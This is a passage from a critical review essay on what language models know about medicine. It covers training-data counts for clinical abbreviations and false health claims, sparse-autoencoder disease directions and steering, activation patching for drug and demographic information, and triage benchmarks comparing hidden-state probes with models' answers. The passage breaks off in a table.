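If codes from a newer classification are missing because they are rare in the training text, counting how often a fact appears there should help predict whether a model knows it. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) did such counts for clinical abbreviations, using models trained on three public, searchable text collections: Dolma, C4 and RedPajama.

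Counting every document that contains an abbreviation would mislead, because "CA" can mean cancer or California. To estimate how often each abbreviation was used in its clinical sense, Jia and colleagues found the documents that contained both it and its full form, had GPT-4o judge a sample of up to 500, and scaled the total by the share that used the clinical sense. Across models, these estimates had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.72 with accuracy on 147 abbreviation meanings, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for raw counts, so leaving out non-clinical uses seems to make the count a better predictor.

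The public internet is a poor sample of what doctors write, though. Jia and colleagues built a second test, MedLingo, from 100 abbreviations in the discharge notes of a US hospital. How often an abbreviation occurred in the notes was barely correlated with how often it occurred in Dolma (0.15). "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in the notes. Jia and colleagues estimated that Dolma has 12 documents from which a reader could learn its meaning, and found none in C4 or RedPajama. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96% on the whole test, was the only model they tested that got "AVSS" right. "GBM", for a type of brain tumour, appears only 1,824 times in the notes but in more than 200,000 Dolma documents.

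Whether a model learns an abbreviation depends on the model's size as well as how often the abbreviation appears in the training data. The four original LLaMA models all trained on RedPajama or its equivalent, but their MedLingo scores rose from 54% for the smallest to 71% for the largest. The larger models learned abbreviations from fewer examples.

A correlation can't show that the documents caused the knowledge, since common abbreviations may also be easier for other reasons. Comparing LLaMA 2 13B with MeLLaMA 13B comes closer to an experiment, because MeLLaMA is the same model with further training on medical text, including real hospital notes. MeLLaMA scored 84% on MedLingo, compared with 61% for the original, and did particularly well on abbreviations that are common in notes and rare online. Its training included notes from the same collection that supplied the MedLingo abbreviations,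 so the gain may be smaller for another hospital's shorthand.

Models learn false claims from the same text. Jia and colleagues chose twelve disputed or debunked claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. For each claim, they estimated the share of supporting documents among those that took a side. In Dolma, the share was 66% for the claim that magnet therapy treats arthritis and 61% for the claim that fluoride causes cancer. The three models with public training text failed to deny either claim. The share was only 31% for vaccines and autism, although that claim had the largest estimated number of supporting documents, 46,000. The share of supporting documents tracked the models' errors better than the number did. Even a large amount of false text apparently causes fewer errors when more text refutes it, but this pattern is tentative because it rests on only twelve claims.

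The wording of the question strongly affected the answers. When asked "Is there any evidence that X causes Y?", four general models denied the false claim in 85% of their responses and supported it in 10%. When asked "How does X cause Y?", which assumes the claim is true, they denied it in only 54% and supported it in 31%. All four models denied that there was evidence of microchips in vaccines, but when asked how vaccines contain microchips, Alpaca and Flan T5 produced technical-sounding explanations. Flan T5 was trained on C4, in which Jia and colleagues estimated that a single document supported the claim. The model can hardly have learned the claim from that text, and it had answered the direct question correctly, so the false premise in the prompt was enough to change its answer.

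## Where diseases, drugs and patient traits are represented in open models

When rewording a question can change a model's answer, its answers are an unreliable guide to what it encodes. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also read and alter the hidden states. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues searched the hidden states of eleven open models for a direction corresponding to each of 17 broad groups of diseases. They then tested whether pushing a model's hidden state along that direction changed its diagnosis.

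### Billing codes as labels

The notes were discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of hospital records. After a patient goes home, a trained coder reads the documentation and assigns diagnosis codes, here from ICD-9, the predecessor of ICD-10. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took only the primary code of each note and grouped the codes into the classification's 17 chapters, most of which correspond to an organ system. They kept at most 1,000 notes per chapter, 8,617 in all, and split them by patient, using one half to find the directions and the other half to test them. They studied five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and six from Google's Gemma family, with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

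Billing codes are convenient labels because experts already assign them in large numbers, but they are a less good record of what is wrong with a patient. Coders copy codes from earlier visits or add them for billing, so the researchers used only the primary code. This puts someone admitted with both pneumonia and heart failure in a single ICD-9 chapter. The chapters also follow filing conventions that doctors don't always share. ICD-9 puts gout, a disease of the joints, in the endocrine and metabolic chapter, so a model that grouped gout with arthritis would score lower.

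The paper's chapter list also has errors. It gives the sense organs their own chapter, which ICD-9 does not, and leaves out injuries. As a result, most of the later names are beside the wrong codes. Circulatory disease, for example, is next to the range for respiratory disease. The steering test's prompt contains the same list. The names are probably right and the ranges wrong, because only 89 notes fall under "sense organs", far too few for the heart-disease codes printed beside that name. The counts per chapter also add up to 9,217, not 8,617. These errors don't invalidate the study, but I'd put little weight on the result for any single chapter.

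A bigger problem is that each note still contained its "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so many notes must have named the disease that the coder later coded.

### Building a direction for a disease group

For each chapter C, Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged a note's hidden states over all its tokens and passed the result through a sparse autoencoder to get a list of features z. They then computed

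v_C = D · (mean z of notes in C − mean z of all other notes)

where D is the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that turns features back into a hidden state. Suppose a "chest pain" feature averages 0.8 on circulatory notes and 0.1 elsewhere, a "cough" feature averages 0.3 on both, and a "fracture" feature averages 0 and 0.2. The circulatory direction is then 0.7 times the chest-pain direction minus 0.2 times the fracture direction, and cough drops out.

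Decoding is linear apart from a constant, which cancels in the subtraction. Each hidden state is the autoencoder's rebuilt version plus an error, so

raw difference of means = v_C + (mean error in C − mean error elsewhere)

v_C is the ordinary difference-of-means direction without the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. As a robustness check, the researchers trained a second autoencoder from scratch for one model, II-Medical-8B. Its chapter directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with the original ones (1 would mean identical). The researchers take this as a sign that the directions don't depend on the particular autoencoder, but both sets approximate the same raw difference, so they could hardly have differed much.

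### What the features respond to

A single feature was often enough to pick out a chapter's notes. At the best layer, the best feature per chapter had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A logistic probe on the whole hidden state, which sets a rough ceiling, reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven. Picking the best of many thousands of features could have inflated the single-feature scores, but in the models where this was checked, scores on held-out notes were within 0.01 of those on the notes used for selection.

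The disease-group signal was nearly as strong in the earliest layers as anywhere else. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret this as one circuit carrying the disease group through the whole network. A simpler explanation is that notes about different disease groups use different words. Cardiac notes, for example, often contain "stent" and "troponin". Early hidden states mostly reflect which word is at each position, so averaging them over a note gives something close to a count of each word in it. The paper has no word-based baseline, so its AUROCs don't show that the models encode anything beyond the notes' wording.

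To test what the features respond to, the researchers took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active on other kinds of text. The averages for the Qwen models are below.

| Text | Active features out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full discharge note from the chapter | 10 (by construction) |
| Name of a diagnosis on its own | 2.0–2.7 |
| Title of the chapter | 1.3–2.9 |
| Discharge note from the neighbouring chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
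| Sentences about geography, sports and food | 0–0.02 |

Notes from the neighbouring chapter are a good control because they are equally long and equally medical. They rule out features that fire on any hospital text. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also conclude that the features respond to the clinical situation rather than its vocabulary, but the test can't show this because heart notes and lung notes differ in their words as well as their patients. A full note has hundreds of relevant words, compared with three in a bare diagnosis. Testing whether the features respond to the situation or the vocabulary would require notes that describe a heart attack without the usual terms, or that use those terms only to rule one out.

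Next they applied the directions, without refitting, to text from a collection of patient questions. The measure was the share of the above-chance signal that survived:

retention = (AUROC on new text − 0.5) / (AUROC on discharge notes − 0.5)

The share of above-chance signal that the models kept on the new text ranged from 45% in Qwen3-8B-Base, where the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.630, to 86% in Qwen3.5-27B, where it fell from 0.868 to 0.815. In all five Qwen models the result beat 2,000 random shufflings of the labels, so the directions don't rest entirely on one hospital's templates. However, an appendix describes the new material as note excerpts, so some of it may still be in clinicians' language. A model can also keep much of its signal and still score poorly. II-Medical-8B kept 76%, but its AUROC on the new text was only 0.646.

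### Steering a diagnosis

To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers had them choose the chapter of each note's principal diagnosis from 17 lettered options. They added the direction for the correct chapter to the hidden state at the last token before the answer. They tried every layer and a range of strengths, picked the best combination on half of the notes, and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter on the other half.

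Four controls kept everything else the same:

- directions built in the same way after shuffling the chapter labels
- the direction of a wrong chapter
- random directions of equal length
- the direction that most directly raises the probability of the correct letter, in case the disease direction was only a disguised push towards "H"

In the last control, pushing Qwen3-8B-Base along the letter directions did not reproduce the effect, and these directions were almost perpendicular to the chapter directions (a cosine of 0.003). For the random directions, the paper gives figures for eight models at the same layer and strength.

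| Model | Layer | Probability of correct letter before | Change with chapter direction | Change with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 0.422 | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 0.581 | +0.041 | −0.017 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 11 | 0.496 | +0.019 | −0.006 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 8 | 0.443 | +0.015 | +0.005 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 8 | 0.099 | +0.006 | −0.035 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 6 | 0.483 | +0.006 | +0.009 |
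| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 5 | 0.321 | +0.002 | −0.032 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 2 | 0.553 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

The Qwen results are fairly convincing, and the three Qwen models missing from the table gained 0.05 to 0.08. The Gemma results are unconvincing because the confidence interval includes zero in the two 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models, and random directions did slightly better than the right one in MedGemma-4B. The paper's headline measure, the "chapter-specific" effect, is the chapter change minus the random change. Gemma-3-27B-pt scores 0.033 on this measure, but nearly all of that comes from the random pushes making its performance worse.

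Vaidyanathan and colleagues give no figures for the shuffled-label and wrong-chapter controls in this test. A direction built from other hospital notes would have been a stricter comparison than a random direction, which is easy to outperform in a space of several thousand dimensions.

Pushing the opposite way lowered the probability of the correct letter, as expected if the models use the direction. Testing whether a diagnosis normally depends on that direction would require ablation experiments like those Elazar and colleagues ran on BERT.

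II-Medical-8B, a Qwen model with further medical training, is an extreme case of a model with recoverable information that doesn't appear in its answers. It gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and scored 6.2%, where guessing would give 5.9%. Yet just before the answer, its hidden states separated the chapters more sharply than those of any other model. Adding the correct direction raised the probability of the right letter from 0.062 to 0.135, while adding random directions raised it by 0.016.

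### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Vaidyanathan and colleagues got better results steering with the autoencoder's version of the direction than with the raw difference of means, tested at the same layers and strengths. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the raw direction raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.003 at best, and the autoencoder version by 0.038. In II-Medical-8B, the best gains were 0.049 with the raw direction and 0.073 with the autoencoder version. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the raw direction made results worse at every strength they tried, while the autoencoder version helped a little at the lowest. Since the two directions differ only by what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, that leftover part seems to interfere with steering.

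*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) goes against much of the earlier evidence. The researchers trained probes for 113 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data, and tested whether adding autoencoder probes to five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, improved the results. The autoencoder probe was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes also didn't help with few examples, unbalanced classes or mislabelled data, and they often did worse than logistic regression on text that differed from the training text.

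AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, casts doubt on steering with autoencoder features. It uses a language model to rate steered text for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the target concept. Autoencoder features did worse than simple baselines, and prompting scored highest. The choice of features was part of the problem, because some respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, kept only features with a measurable effect on output and nearly tripled the autoencoder's score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled forum posts to choose features and came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though prompting still scored highest.

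Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with part of the network frozen at random values, so that either the feature directions or the patterns that activate them could not be learned. These partly frozen autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily a language model could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. Individual features can also be unstable. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), a study of a small model of patient records, only 21% of features reappeared when training started from a different random seed.

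Feature labels also need checking. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a Gemma-2 feature that a public database described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it fired on heart-valve replacements.

A plain probe is at least as good as an autoencoder for reading a label that researchers already have, such as an ICD chapter, and it needs much less compute. Autoencoders make more sense for finding things nobody has labelled. They also steered better on discharge notes, but that result comes from three models, and the raw direction might do better at a layer chosen to suit it.

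### More correct diagnoses, and clinicians' preferences

Shifting a letter's probability by a few points has little clinical value, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also had three models write out a diagnosis while they applied the correct chapter's direction at every token. On 1,624 held-out notes per model, this gave 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred. In Qwen3-8B-Base, steering changed whether the diagnosis was correct on 74 notes. About 46 became right and 28 became wrong, a net gain of 18. Random directions gave no such gain, and wrong-chapter directions made the diagnoses worse.

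The experiment steered the model towards the correct chapter every time, so the researchers had to know that chapter in advance. As they point out, a hospital usually knows which department a patient is in, but a cardiology ward also has patients whose main problem is in the lungs. A hospital could also put the department in the prompt. In the lettered task, telling a model that it was a specialist in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points across ten models, and naming the wrong specialty lowered it only slightly. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the pattern matches AxBench, where prompting beat steering.

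The clinician comparison tested whether activity along a direction predicts which answers doctors prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered orthopaedic questions under three prompts: no role, an orthopaedic role and an unrelated specialist role. Before anyone rated the answers, the researchers recorded how strongly each one activated the musculoskeletal direction relative to the average of all 17 directions, and predicted that raters would prefer the answer with the higher relative activation. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which prompt had produced them.

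Excluding ties, the prediction was right in 55.7% of 194 judgements, which is compatible with guessing (p = 0.13). It was right in 66% of judgements in the half of pairs with the larger activation gaps, and in 76% (38 of 50) in the top quarter. The paper stresses these two higher figures. The analysis plan in its appendix lists the overall test and a breakdown by type of comparison, but no split by gap. Both raters judged the same pairs, so the 194 judgements aren't independent and the p-values are too low.

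The agreement may simply reflect how much of each answer is about bones and joints. With the unrelated role, the model brought up its assigned specialty, and one rater complained of "unnecessary hematology framing" in an answer about a knee replacement. Such an answer has fewer words about bones and joints, which would make it activate the musculoskeletal direction less and appeal less to orthopaedic raters. Counting orthopaedic words might have predicted their preferences just as well. The raters preferred the answer with no role to the one with the unrelated role by 50 to 20, and to the one with the matching orthopaedic role by 41 to 23, partly because the roles led the model to invent details such as a patient's blood pressure.

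### Drug groups, and which layers matter

Sorting notes by organ system takes little medical knowledge when the notes name the disease, because someone with no training could sort most of them with a dictionary. A better test of stored knowledge would use a question whose answer isn't in the text, such as which of two compounds constricts blood vessels.

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used questions of this kind on two models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a Llama model with biomedical training. The models chose correctly 90% and 92% of the time. To find where the knowledge sits, Khwaja and colleagues used activation patching, in which one copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. The original question might ask for a vasoconstrictor, with ergotamine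 as the right answer. The altered question names a different drug group, which makes the other option right. One then runs the altered question again with a single state copied over from the original run, and computes

patching effect = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Each term is the model's preference for ergotamine over the other option. If the preference is +3 in the original run, −2 in the altered run and +1 after patching, the effect is 3/5, or 0.6. An effect of 0 means the copied state made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer.

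Patching the hidden states at the words naming the drug group had a strong effect in the first ten layers, especially at tokens in the middle of the name. Khwaja and colleagues conclude that early layers store knowledge of drug groups. I think this goes further than the result supports. The two questions differ only in those words, so copying their earliest hidden states amounts to changing the question back. The result shows that information about which group the question names is still at those positions in the first ten layers, but the model could link "vasoconstrictor" to ergotamine later. Patching only the feed-forward outputs, in windows of about ten layers, gave a similar result, with an effect of 0.76 at the drug-group words. This is better evidence that these layers do some relevant processing, although each window covers a third of the network.

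Their probes provide weaker evidence. A probe using the hidden states summed over the drug-group name told alpha-agonists from alpha-antagonists almost perfectly at every layer, and even before the first layer. But it only had to distinguish two fixed phrases, which it could do from any difference in spelling. Probes on single tokens did much worse, as one would expect when the phrases share most of their words.

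In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) mapped where five models represent ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. They measured how well hidden states cluster by medical category, how sensitive the answer is to a layer's weights, and how much the answer worsens when a layer is removed. They also used activation patching. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, the combined results suggested layers 0–5 for age, 0–9 and 15–40 for symptoms, 0–5 or 27–37 for diseases, and 15–45 for drugs. They conclude that most medical knowledge is in the first half of this model. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most of the analyses pointed to the second half.

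These maps are rough. The clustering measure, the silhouette score, compares a point's average distance to its own group (a) with its distance to the nearest other group (b):

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for how well prompts group by category runs from −1 to 1. The best score for symptoms or diseases in any of the five models was 0.24, and in Gemma all such scores were negative, so prompts tended to lie closer to another category than to their own. For Llama, the best scores for symptoms, diseases and drugs came at layers 63, 58 and 75 or later, well into the second half of the model. Marinescu and colleagues' map points to the first half partly because they marked the layers where the score rose fastest, not those where it was highest. Their patching effects for drug doses averaged 5.16 across the layers of Qwen-32B, with a standard deviation of 7.84, on a scale that normally runs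 from 0 to 1. Such values appear when the original and altered runs barely differ, so that the formula divides by a number close to zero. Some prompts also have little to do with medicine, such as an age prompt about when a person legally becomes an adult.

Put side by side, the studies agree on less than their conclusions suggest.

| Study | Models | What the researchers did | Layers that stood out |
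|---|---|---|---|
| Khwaja and colleagues | Llama-based, 8B | Patched the words naming a drug group | First third |
| Marinescu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Four methods, for drugs | From about 20% to 55% of depth |
| Marinescu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen-32B | Four methods, all topics | Mostly second half |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Five Qwen models | Added a disease direction at the last token | 60–85% of depth |
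| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Six Gemma models | Added a disease direction at the last token | First quarter |

The Llama results partly overlap, and two quite different studies point to late layers in Qwen models, so the model family may matter. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the methods. Patching the words of a question finds layers where the information is still held at those words, while steering at the last token finds layers where the answer can still be changed. Neither method shows where a fact is stored, and a layer where information is easy to read isn't necessarily a good place to intervene. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the difference in effect between the weakest and strongest steering was 0.283 at some layers and 0.022 at others, although the disease group was about equally readable at both.

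### Gender and race

Patient traits allow a cleaner test because researchers can change a trait while keeping the disease the same. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct to write short cases of patients with a given disease. The model made 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients female. In US studies, the figures are about 64% and 76%.

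They then ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model, saved the feed-forward output at the word "Male", and used it to replace the output at the last token of the disease name. The effect of this patch was concentrated at layer 18, near the middle of the network. The patch did little at its original strength, but at double strength or more, every case the model wrote was about a man, and the text stayed about as fluent as before.

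In the study's most persuasive test, Ahsan and colleagues took the patch from the word "prostate" in a request for a prostate cancer case that never mentioned a man. They applied it to sentences about nurses, secretaries and teachers that the model had completed with "she". At a suitable strength, the patch changed the gender in 25 of 26 sentences. The same internal pattern thus conveys maleness in contexts that share almost no words, as one would expect of a concept. The disease directions have not yet been shown to do this.

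Race was harder to locate. Patches affected it both at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20, and patching a single layer changed the patient's race less reliably than it changed gender. Patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better, which suggests that information about race is spread across more layers.

To test whether these traits affect clinical judgements, Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, excluding any that mentioned depression, and prompted the model to judge whether each patient was at risk of depression. They assigned each patient a gender or race only by patching, and for the gender comparison they first removed gendered words from the summaries. The patches changed some of the answers. In one case, the answer with the male patch was that nothing directly indicated a risk, while the answer with the female patch listed the patient's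 anxiety and eviction as reasons for concern. Race patches produced similar differences, with one patient judged at risk when patched as Black but not when patched as white. Both sides of each comparison received the same kind of patch, so general disruption to the model is unlikely to explain the differences. Depression is diagnosed more often in women and in Black adults in the United States, so the model may have picked up a real difference in rates. But the task was to judge each patient from her own history, which was the same under both patches.

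In their follow-up, Ahsan and Wallace used sparse autoencoders to look for race in two Gemma-2 models. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes mentioned race, yet a single feature predicted whether a patient was Black or white with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. The feature activated on "African American" and on mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use. When they increased it and asked whether a patient was likely to become belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 points in one model and 80 in the other. Increasing a feature for white patients changed the share by at most 9 points. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason, even though the feature affected their answers. Because the feature also activates on gunshot wounds, it may raise predictions of violence through that association as well as through race.

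In the simple task of inventing cases of cocaine abuse, removing the feature reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%, while a prompt asking the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. But with realistic notes, removing all the race-related features that Ahsan and Wallace had identified changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race narrowed the gap between Black and white patients more than removal did in four of five tasks. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is entangled with clinical concepts in longer notes, so a feature with a purely medical name could also encode race.

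## Triage: emergencies recoverable inside a model but missed in its answer

Someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot mainly needs to know whether to go to hospital now. Researchers have graded this kind of advice and also searched models' hidden states for signs that a case is an emergency. In several small open models, a simple probe of the hidden states identifies dangerous cases far better than the models' own answers do. How much better depends a good deal on how the researchers score the answers.

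### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within the next four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues collected 960 of its answers for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Each of these 60 vignettes (short written patient cases) had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex and sometimes added a practical obstacle or a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

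The model had to choose one of four levels:

- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: book an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: be seen within a day or two
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

Three physicians set the correct level. For half of the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels.

On the vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health got 93.0% of the B cases and 76.9% of the C cases right, but only 35.2% of the A cases and 48.4% of the D cases, which were the emergencies. In the other 51.6% of its answers to emergencies, it under-triaged, meaning its advice was less urgent than the patient needed. That figure, which made headlines, represents 33 of 64 answers. The 64 answers covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin).

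| Vignette | Under-triaged answers |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with findings | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with blood tests | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and it under-triaged none of these cases in 128 answers. The 51.6% figure therefore mostly reflects one asthma patient and is a poor estimate of how often the system misses emergencies in general.

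In the asthma case, the model's explanation described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but played this down because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". The model still advised waiting. No probe is needed to recover the warning sign here, because the model stated it in its explanation.

An irrelevant detail could also change the response. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health showed a banner linking to a crisis line in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, but in none when it also contained normal blood results. Race and sex had no significant effect on triage, although the difference in under-triage between Black and white patients could still be anywhere from −8 to +14 points.

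### The same emergencies in other formats

In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team, who replied that the prompt had forbidden follow-up questions. They said that when OpenAI let the model answer naturally, it asked for more context in over 80% of the worrying cases. However, OpenAI was checking its own product, and asking someone for context is different from sending them to hospital.

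In an independent replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the baseline variant of each vignette, on which ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies. They varied the wording (the original text or a message in a patient's own style) and the answer format (a required letter or a free answer). Two language models acting as judges converted the free answers into letters. The table shows how many answers sent the patient to the emergency department, with a range where the judges disagreed.

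| Emergency | Original wording, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter | Patient's wording, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with blood tests | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 12 of 12 | 5–6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
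| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 35.4% | 20.8% | 50.0% |

When asked for a letter, every model sent the ketoacidosis patient (second row) to the emergency department. In free text, they wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they often marked this as C. A physician who reviewed one such answer rated it safe. Across all 720 free-text answers to the patient-style messages, about 60% made the advice depend on information the model didn't yet have.

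In an earlier experiment by the same group, models gave the right advice less often when forced to answer with a letter, the opposite of the later result. On an asthma case that language models had written under a physician's direction, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none of the letter runs and all 25 of the free ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but they have since withdrawn that as a general claim.

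Their design can't separate what the models advised from how the judges scored it, because each format produced a new answer. It also leaves the symptom-only asthma case unresolved. In every format, most answers fell short of D, but the reviewing physician doubted that D was the only defensible level for a patient who can still speak in full sentences.

C is an accepted answer for 38 of the benchmark's 60 vignettes, so a program that always answered C would score 63%. The six models scored between 78.7% and 84.4%, depending on the format, which is only about 15 to 21 percentage points above that baseline.

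Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is a blinded comparison of answers to respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of its 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Graders found that the three models mentioned every warning sign in 88%, 78% and 68% of high-risk answers and gave acceptable triage advice in 84%, 72% and 62%. These similar rates suggest that many of the misses began with an overlooked sign, but the totals don't show whether the answers that omitted a sign were also the ones with unacceptable triage advice.

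### Evidence that arrives one question at a time

A triage nurse learns about a patient gradually. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* by cutting off nurse–patient conversations at five points and asking six models for an urgency level each time. They scored agreement with the correct level by weighted kappa, which penalises larger errors more and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

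The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 when given a completed hospital record. They did worse on the conversations, wherever these were cut off, and hardly improved after the first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint. Deleting turns from the first half of the remaining conversation made almost no difference. In another test of 50 conversations, the models and three clinicians could choose when to commit to a triage level. The clinicians generally waited longer and scored 0.89 to 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30.

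Srirag and colleagues conclude that models extract the evidence but fail to integrate it. When shown only the later turns, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could both list warning signs, and they listed more for sicker patients. In four open models, the probability of the correct triage level fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six (the average of −ln p rose by 0.74 to 1.82).

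However, only Claude and GPT had to list warning signs. The open models drafted the patient's main complaint from the later turns, and the drafts by Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B came fairly close to the real one (a cosine similarity of 0.57 to 0.77). Those two models therefore extracted useful information even as the correct triage level became less probable, but this doesn't show that they recognized the danger. The probability of the correct level would also fall if a model became more confident in a wrong middle level, even if its answer never changed. The clinicians' scores do show that the conversations, which language models had written, contained enough evidence.

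Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that the main weakness arises earlier, when models fail to ask the questions they should. They cite a trial with 1,298 members of the public in which three older models named the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios on their own, but in less than 34.5% when people described the problem to them. No probe could recover a detail that the patient never mentioned, because it isn't in the model's hidden states.

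### A probe that finds hazards the answers miss

In March 2026, researchers tested whether hazards described in a message could be detected inside a model. They used 400 messages, half of them from real patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Physicians had labelled 144 of the messages as hazards. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, whether each message contained a clinical hazard that required action. It flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign messages.

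The researchers then trained a linear probe at each of the model's 28 layers, and the best one reached an AUROC of 0.982. They subtracted 45.1% from 98.2% and reported a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points.

That subtraction mixes two different quantities. Sensitivity is the share of hazards caught at one particular cut-off, while AUROC measures how well a score ranks hazards above benign messages across all cut-offs. For a plain yes-or-no answer, the two are linked by

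AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

where specificity is the share of benign messages left unflagged. Qwen's answers come to (0.451 + 0.844) / 2, or 0.65, against 0.98 for the probe. One can also compare sensitivities. The probe classified 96.25% of messages correctly, which leaves 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it caught 129 of 144, or 89.6%. On a common scale, then, the gap is still at least 44 points.

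Scoring accounts for much more of the gap in sensitivity. The researchers counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead, a natural choice because the prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message. A refined list raised Qwen's sensitivity to 72.9%, so about 40 of the 79 supposed misses were probably not misses. That leaves a gap of between 17 and 27 points. Twenty-one of the hazards were also privacy problems, and a sensible answer to one of those needn't mention a doctor or an ambulance.

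The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled messages, about 320 at a time, so it could learn what these physicians counted as a hazard, including unfilled prescriptions and privacy breaches. The model had only a general instruction. A fairer comparison would give the model labelled examples too.

### Physician-written hazards and real benign messages

The 400 messages came from two sources, and the mix was badly unbalanced.

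| Source | Hazards | Benign |
|---|---|---|
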